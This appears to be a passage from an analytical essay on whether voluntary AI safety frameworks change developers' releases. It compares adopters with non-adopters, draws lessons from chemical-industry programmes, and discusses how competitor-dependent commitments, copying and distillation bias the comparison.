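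The grades suggest different explanations for different adopters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score higher than the non-adopters in all three areas, as we would expect if culture or resources mattered a great deal. Meta and xAI lead the non-adopters by the most in Risk Assessment and trail them in Current Harms. We would expect this pattern if the framework made companies run and publish tests but changed little else, or if regulators or critics pressed them to publish test results.

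### Matching on capability

An analyst can deal with capability by pairing each non-adopter's model with an equally capable one from an adopter. DeepSeek V4 shows how much depends on the choice of partner:

- GPT-5 was about equally capable overall, but it came out eight months earlier, when laws and public expectations were different.
- GPT-5.4 mini was available at the same time and had a similar overall rating, but it was a small, cheap model and not OpenAI's flagship.
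- Opus 4.6 matched V4 in science and came out only about two months earlier, but it was much better at hacking.

It makes sense to match models separately for each kind of risk. For biology, Opus 4.6 is the best match of the three. Anthropic had run human uplift trials with that model, whereas DeepSeek mentioned no biology tests for V4, so capability is a poor explanation for the difference. For hacking, GPT-5.4 mini is closer, and an analyst should look up what OpenAI did for the mini model rather than assume it was treated like the flagship.

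Matching also changes how the developers compare on access. GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's narrower hacking tasks. Anthropic later released the more capable Opus 4.8 to the general public, so even a developer with Anthropic's framework might not have restricted GLM-5.2 to vetted partners. The remaining difference is that Z.ai gave away GLM-5.2's weights, while Anthropic kept control of its models' weights.

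The number of possible pairs falls quickly as the analyst matches on more traits. A good match for V4 would be an open-weight model of similar capability, released in spring 2026 by a Chinese company with a safety framework, but no Chinese company in the index has such a framework.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

When analysts can't measure a trait, they can still work out how much it would have to matter. Suppose that a careful culture raises a company's grade by g points, and that a share a of adopters has such a culture, compared with a share n of non-adopters. The part of the gap that culture produces is

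$$g \times (a - n)$$

If every adopter had a careful culture and no non-adopter did, culture would have to be worth 1.78 points to explain the whole gap in Risk Assessment, which is possible because it is less than the difference between an F and a C. If 80% of adopters and 25% of non-adopters had a careful culture, it would have to be worth 3.2 points, which is nearly the difference between an F and a B plus, and no company got a grade that high in Risk Assessment.

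Suppose instead that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a careful culture, and that it accounts for their entire grades. Culture would then explain 1.38 of the 1.78 points. The other 0.40 comes from Meta's and xAI's grades, so something else must explain it.

The gap in Current Harms is much less robust. If three of the five adopters and none of the non-adopters had the trait, it would only have to raise their scores by about 0.76 points each to account for the whole gap.

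The permutation test can be adjusted in a similar way. Suppose that a hidden trait is the real reason the five best companies did well in Risk Assessment, and that it also multiplies a company's odds of adopting a framework by G. Given that exactly five of the nine companies adopt one, the chance that they are the same five is

$$\frac{G^5}{G^5 + 20G^4 + 60G^3 + 40G^2 + 5G}$$

The numbers in the denominator are the numbers of ways to choose five companies so that five, four, three, two or one of them have the trait. When G is 1, the trait has no influence on adoption and the chance is the original 1 in 126. The chance passes 5%, a common cut-off for ruling out luck, when G is about 2.6, and reaches 27% when G is 10.

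Odds ten times as high would mean, for example, that a company with a cautious founder had an 80% chance of adopting a framework and one without had a 29% chance. A gap that size is plausible, so a hidden trait with an effect of ordinary size could make the perfect match between frameworks and grades unsurprising.

### Studies of voluntary programmes in other industries

Researchers have studied voluntary safety and environmental programmes with thousands of participants, where they can adjust for differences between participants much better than they can with nine AI companies. Even so, two of the best-known studies reached opposite conclusions.

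#### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical manufacturers created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust. Their trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress with no required outside review, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

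King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used a government register of toxic emissions that covered both members and non-members, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each facility, they estimated what a typical plant of its size and type would emit and measured how far the facility's emissions were above or below that figure.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme. A simple comparison of emissions would therefore have made it look harmful even if it had no effect. King and Lenox instead compared how fast firms improved, adjusting for each firm's size, how well known it was, its initial pollution and how polluting its sector was. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

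King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any fixed trait, such as a long-standing culture. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but this comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox therefore had reasonable evidence that the programme didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed improvement down. They add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

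*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) revisited the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. To deal with self-selection, it used instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but shouldn't otherwise affect a plant's pollution. It too found no sign that membership reduced pollution, and members' plants emitted more than comparable ones.

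#### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for managing a company's effect on the environment. Certified facilities must review their practices, plan improvements and make particular people responsible for them. Certification usually involves an outside auditor and can cost a facility more than $100,000 at the start.

Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* examined 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had been certified by the end of 2001. It measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which each facility was breaking air pollution rules. Certified facilities were breaking the rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a small raw difference.

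Potoski and Prakash then used a two-step model, first estimating how likely each facility was to join from its size, past compliance, emissions, inspections and neighbourhood. They then estimated the effect of joining on compliance, correcting for unmeasured factors that might influence both joining and compliance. To separate the two steps, they assumed that a facility's emissions affected whether it joined but had no direct effect on compliance, since the rules mostly specify equipment and procedures.

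After this adjustment, certification reduced the time facilities spent breaking the rules by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. The estimated effect was 7.7 points before rounding, but the observed gap in certified facilities' favour was only 1.1 points. Under the selection-bias formula, the 6.6-point difference is bias in the opposite direction, so the model implies that certified facilities would have done worse than the rest without certification.

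Most of the estimated effect therefore appears only after the adjustment. The result held up when Potoski and Prakash tried other statistical models. But they didn't know which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined, so some of the effect attributed to ISO 14001 may come from those programmes.

#### Why the results differ

Both pairs of researchers favour outside checks as the explanation. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits stopped certified facilities from ignoring the standard, and regulators and plant managers told them much the same in interviews. King and Lenox point to the American nuclear industry, where self-regulation appears to have worked with a government regulator ready to step in.

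Audits may not be enough by themselves, though. When Responsible Care later brought in outside certification, members' emissions didn't begin to fall any faster relative to other plants. The studies also measured different outcomes, compliance for ISO 14001 and emissions for Responsible Care. Compliance may be easier to improve, since a facility can follow every rule and still pollute heavily. But Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that ISO 14001 members also polluted less on average.

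#### Where the analogy holds and fails

AI safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that companies write their own rules, usually set their own targets and mostly judge their own progress. The companies also share a reputation, since a disaster at one AI developer could bring regulation for all of them. Responsible Care gives a reason to doubt that publishing a framework changes much unless someone outside the company can check its conduct and punish it.

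The studies also show that selection bias can run in either direction, since the firms that adopt voluntary standards aren't always the more careful ones. In the chemical industry the dirtier firms joined, and ISO 14001 attracted facilities with middling records more than those with perfect or terrible ones. Some AI companies may likewise have adopted frameworks because they needed protection from criticism. If so, the raw gap between adopters and non-adopters would understate the frameworks' effect.

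The analogy is weaker on enforcement, because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. This makes the frameworks of 2026 more like the nuclear industry's system than like Responsible Care. The nuclear industry also had few companies, but regulation limited competition between them, whereas AI developers compete fiercely.

The outcomes also differ in frequency. Factories release pollution all the time, so researchers can measure whether it rises or falls. The disasters that AI frameworks are meant to prevent are rare, so several years without one would be little evidence about any company's policy.

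AI also has no equivalent of the emissions register, which required members and non-members to report the same things. Government tests of released models are the closest substitute, but they cover only a few models and can't show what developers checked before launch.

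## When one group's releases influence the other's

Every adjustment so far relies on the assumption that one developer's releases don't affect another's. The notation requires this because Y1 and Y0, a release's outcomes with and without a framework, have fixed values only if they don't depend on which other companies have frameworks.

"No interference" is the statistical assumption that treating one subject doesn't affect another subject's outcome. It is reasonable in a trial of a blood-pressure drug, because one patient's pill doesn't change another patient's blood pressure. It fails in many vaccine trials, because vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated people around them. AI developers are closer to the vaccine case, since they compete for the same customers, read one another's safety documents and may train on one another's models.

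Suppose two groups of companies are alike except for their frameworks. If neither group reacted to the other, adopters would wait 60 days before a release and non-adopters 20, so the effect of frameworks would be 40 days. The table, with invented numbers, shows what happens when one group reacts:

| Reaction | Adopters' wait | Non-adopters' wait | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 20 days | 40 days |
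| Adopters hurry because rivals launch early | 45 days | 20 days | 25 days |
| Adopters take more care after a rival's launch goes wrong | 70 days | 20 days | 50 days |
| Non-adopters copy adopters' tests | 60 days | 35 days | 25 days |
| Non-adopters hurry to exploit adopters' delays | 60 days | 10 days | 50 days |

Reactions can also cancel out when the two groups are compared. If competition shortens every developer's wait before release by 15 days, the gap between the groups is still 40 days, even though every model comes out sooner.

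### Commitments that depend on competitors

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose safety frameworks consider how much risk their models add beyond what competitors' models already pose: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a company might lower its own protections after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

The most explicit clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI can use the clause only if it rigorously confirms what has happened, judges that adjusting its requirements wouldn't meaningfully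 increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the adjustment and stays more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account in a less visible way. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not separately require itself to acknowledge this step publicly.

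Google DeepMind does something similar when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) gives the example of similarly capable models that have few protections, in which case "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise in that passage to announce such a judgement or to stay ahead of the weakest competitor. It argues, as it did in the September 2025 version, that some protections help society much less unless every relevant organisation adopts them.

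Anthropic changed its position the most. Under its old policy, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced this with commitments for three situations, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains in its July version:

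- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant.
- If all the relevant competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay if necessary.
- If one competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

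The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic's main test for these is whether a model could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic plans to maintain its current level of protection against models helping with known biological weapons whatever competitors do, so the new conditions have little effect on the biology filters in its 2026 releases. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances.

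Meta is harder to classify, because its current framework has no explicit clause about competitors' safeguards. Under the 2025 version, the test was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* pointed out that a model might not meet this test simply because another model could do the same thing. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, the main test became whether a model would "substantially contribute", which leaves less room for that exemption. But Meta also weakened its response to a "critical" risk from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

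#### Does pausing alone help?

Anthropic (2026) said it dropped its unilateral promise because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition". Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly says that fixed risk limits could hold a developer back if others use weaker safeguards.

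In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of a different danger, a collective race to the bottom. They objected that, under all the developers' frameworks, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Zvi raised a similar worry in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?" The institute's panel isn't neutral, because it includes several prominent researchers and advocates who are very concerned about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes.

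Anthropic's argument is strongest for a pause in development, which could make a company lose its lead. It is weaker for filters and access limits, since Anthropic reports that it introduced its biological and chemical safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs". Comparing risk with the latest competitor can also lower standards across the industry, because each company can defend its own choice by staying slightly more protective than the least careful one. OpenAI's conditions only partly fix this. Conditions can also raise standards, as Anthropic's promises to match better protections show.

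No developer is publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses to lower its safeguards. OpenAI has not announced any such adjustment, and Anthropic wrote in July that the situation in which one company pauses while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". The closest case is gpt-oss. OpenAI argued that Kimi K2 and Qwen had already reached a similar level in biology, but it had also judged gpt-oss to be below its "High" threshold, so it didn't need the clause.

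The lack of announcements is better evidence that OpenAI hasn't invoked its clause than that Google hasn't, because OpenAI promised to announce it. Zhu found that even formal revisions often contain changes that companies don't clearly identify. Competition can also lead a company to change its framework without invoking a clause, and Anthropic's February revision is a documented example.

### Copying safety practice

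Frameworks could also lead companies without them to be more careful. If a non-adopter copies an adopter's tests, model cards or refusal training, its releases no longer show what would happen without frameworks, and the measured gap between the two groups understates the frameworks' effect.

When Anthropic wrote its first safety framework, it hoped other developers would imitate it. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later built filters for biological weapons similar to its own. The dates are fairly consistent with imitation, but METR was promoting the same idea to the whole industry, and Anthropic has an interest in taking credit.

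The frameworks' wording provides firmer evidence of copying between adopters. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the sources that informed its own. Its September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the approach might change with "experience and insights on the projected capabilities of future frontier models". Nine months later, xAI used the same words in its framework, in a passage that otherwise closely follows Google's. OpenAI and Meta both select risks partly by asking whether they are "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable".

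Companies whose frameworks share wording may still follow different practices, but the overlap means that twelve frameworks can't be treated as twelve independent experiments. If one company's rule is ineffective, the companies that copied it may have the same problem.

The evidence that adopters influence non-adopters is weaker. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed the shared Chinese safety commitments, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such commitments "generic and used only as a reference". DeepSeek's safety report on R1 uses public benchmarks that Western developers also use, but peer review explains the report at least as well as imitation does. Mistral's plan for outside testing of Mistral Large 4 also resembles adopters' practice, though the European code could have prompted it.

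The Institute credits Z.ai with some useful measures for handling incidents and risks from internal use, and Alibaba with safety work by its Qwen and security teams. None of this shows where the companies got the ideas. An analyst could learn more by checking whether a non-adopter starts using a test soon after an adopter publishes it, and whether the non-adopter cites the adopter.

Copying also affects the before-and-after method. Suppose xAI's policy led it to publish model cards 40 days sooner, and a comparison developer responded by publishing its own 10 days sooner. Subtracting the comparison developer's change would give an effect of 30 days instead of 40, because it would count those 10 days as an industry trend when xAI's policy had caused them.

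### Training on a competitor's answers

A developer can also copy the abilities of a competitor's model through distillation, by training on that model's answers. DeepSeek openly demonstrated the technique with about 800,000 training examples, most of them generated by its own model, R1, which it used to make smaller models from Alibaba and Meta much better at reasoning. xAI's framework cites DeepSeek's paper as evidence that distilling a model's reasoning can quickly reproduce advanced abilities with far less computing power, and lists measures against large-scale copying among xAI's security protections.

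Developers have also accused competitors of training on their models' answers without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this. During the peer review of its R1 paper, DeepSeek replied that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included some AI-written text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three non-adopters, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. That accusation rests largely on Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders can't check.

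Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can transfer abilities much more easily than safeguards. If a developer collects answers only about mathematics and programming, they contain few refusals for its model to learn from. The developer also can't copy a filter that runs on Anthropic's servers, because the filter isn't part of the answers. Some protection may still carry over by accident. Claude Fable 5 passes flagged biology questions to an older model, so a competitor that asks those questions collects the older model's answers instead of Fable's.

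When a non-adopter's model is as capable as an adopter's but has weaker safeguards, this may be partly because the non-adopter copied the abilities without having to build the protections. The difference in safeguards doesn't show what the adopter would have released without a framework, because a company that develops dangerous abilities itself may learn about the dangers and add some protections even if no policy requires them.

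Distillation can also hide an effect on timing. Suppose an adopter's framework makes it wait 60 days before releasing a model instead of 20. A non-adopter then needs 100 days to collect the model's answers and train its own model, and waits another 20 days before release. Its model comes out on day 180 instead of day 140. The framework has delayed both releases by 40 days, but the non-adopter's recorded wait is 20 days either way. The comparison would correctly show the 40-day effect on the adopter but miss the delay to its competitor.

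### One developer without a framework, or none at all

To separate these effects, let Y(f, s) be the outcome of a release when the developer's own framework status is f, which is 1 or 0, and a share s of the other developers have frameworks. Suppose an analyst has somehow removed all selection bias. Then the comparison estimates Y(1, s) − Y(0, s), the effect of one company's framework while the rest of today's market stays as it is. Someone who asks what releases would look like if no developer had a framework wants to know Y(0, 0) instead. The two are related by

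$$Y(1,s) - Y(0,0) = \big[Y(1,s) - Y(0,s)\big] + \big[Y(0,s) - Y(0,0)\big]$$

The last bracket is the effect of other companies' frameworks on a company that has none. In the example where non-adopters copied adopters' tests, the three waits are 60, 35 and 20 days, so the company's own framework adds 25 days and other companies' frameworks add 15, for a total of 40. If non-adopters instead hurry to exploit adopters' delays, the waits are 60, 10 and 20 days. The company's own framework then appears to add 50 days, but 10 of those arise only because a company without a framework hurries when its competitors have them.

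Copying may affect some outcomes more than others. Developers without safety frameworks report almost no dangerous capability evaluations, so there is little sign that copying has narrowed the gap in testing, though they may run tests they don't report. Copying could have narrowed the gap in refusal training more, since some of these developers' models refuse many harmful requests, but Chinese law could also explain those refusals.

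No release from 2026 can show Y(0, 0), the outcome when no developer has a framework, because every developer now competes with others that have one. Releases from before September 2023 come closest. OpenAI reportedly tested GPT-4 for six months when no developer had a framework, so developers may test their models even without frameworks. But GPT-4 was much weaker than today's models and faced fewer competitors.

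Without voluntary safety frameworks, the laws would probably differ too. Anthropic says that these frameworks helped inform the rules in California, New York and the European Union. Governments might otherwise have required less of developers, or written stricter rules of their own.
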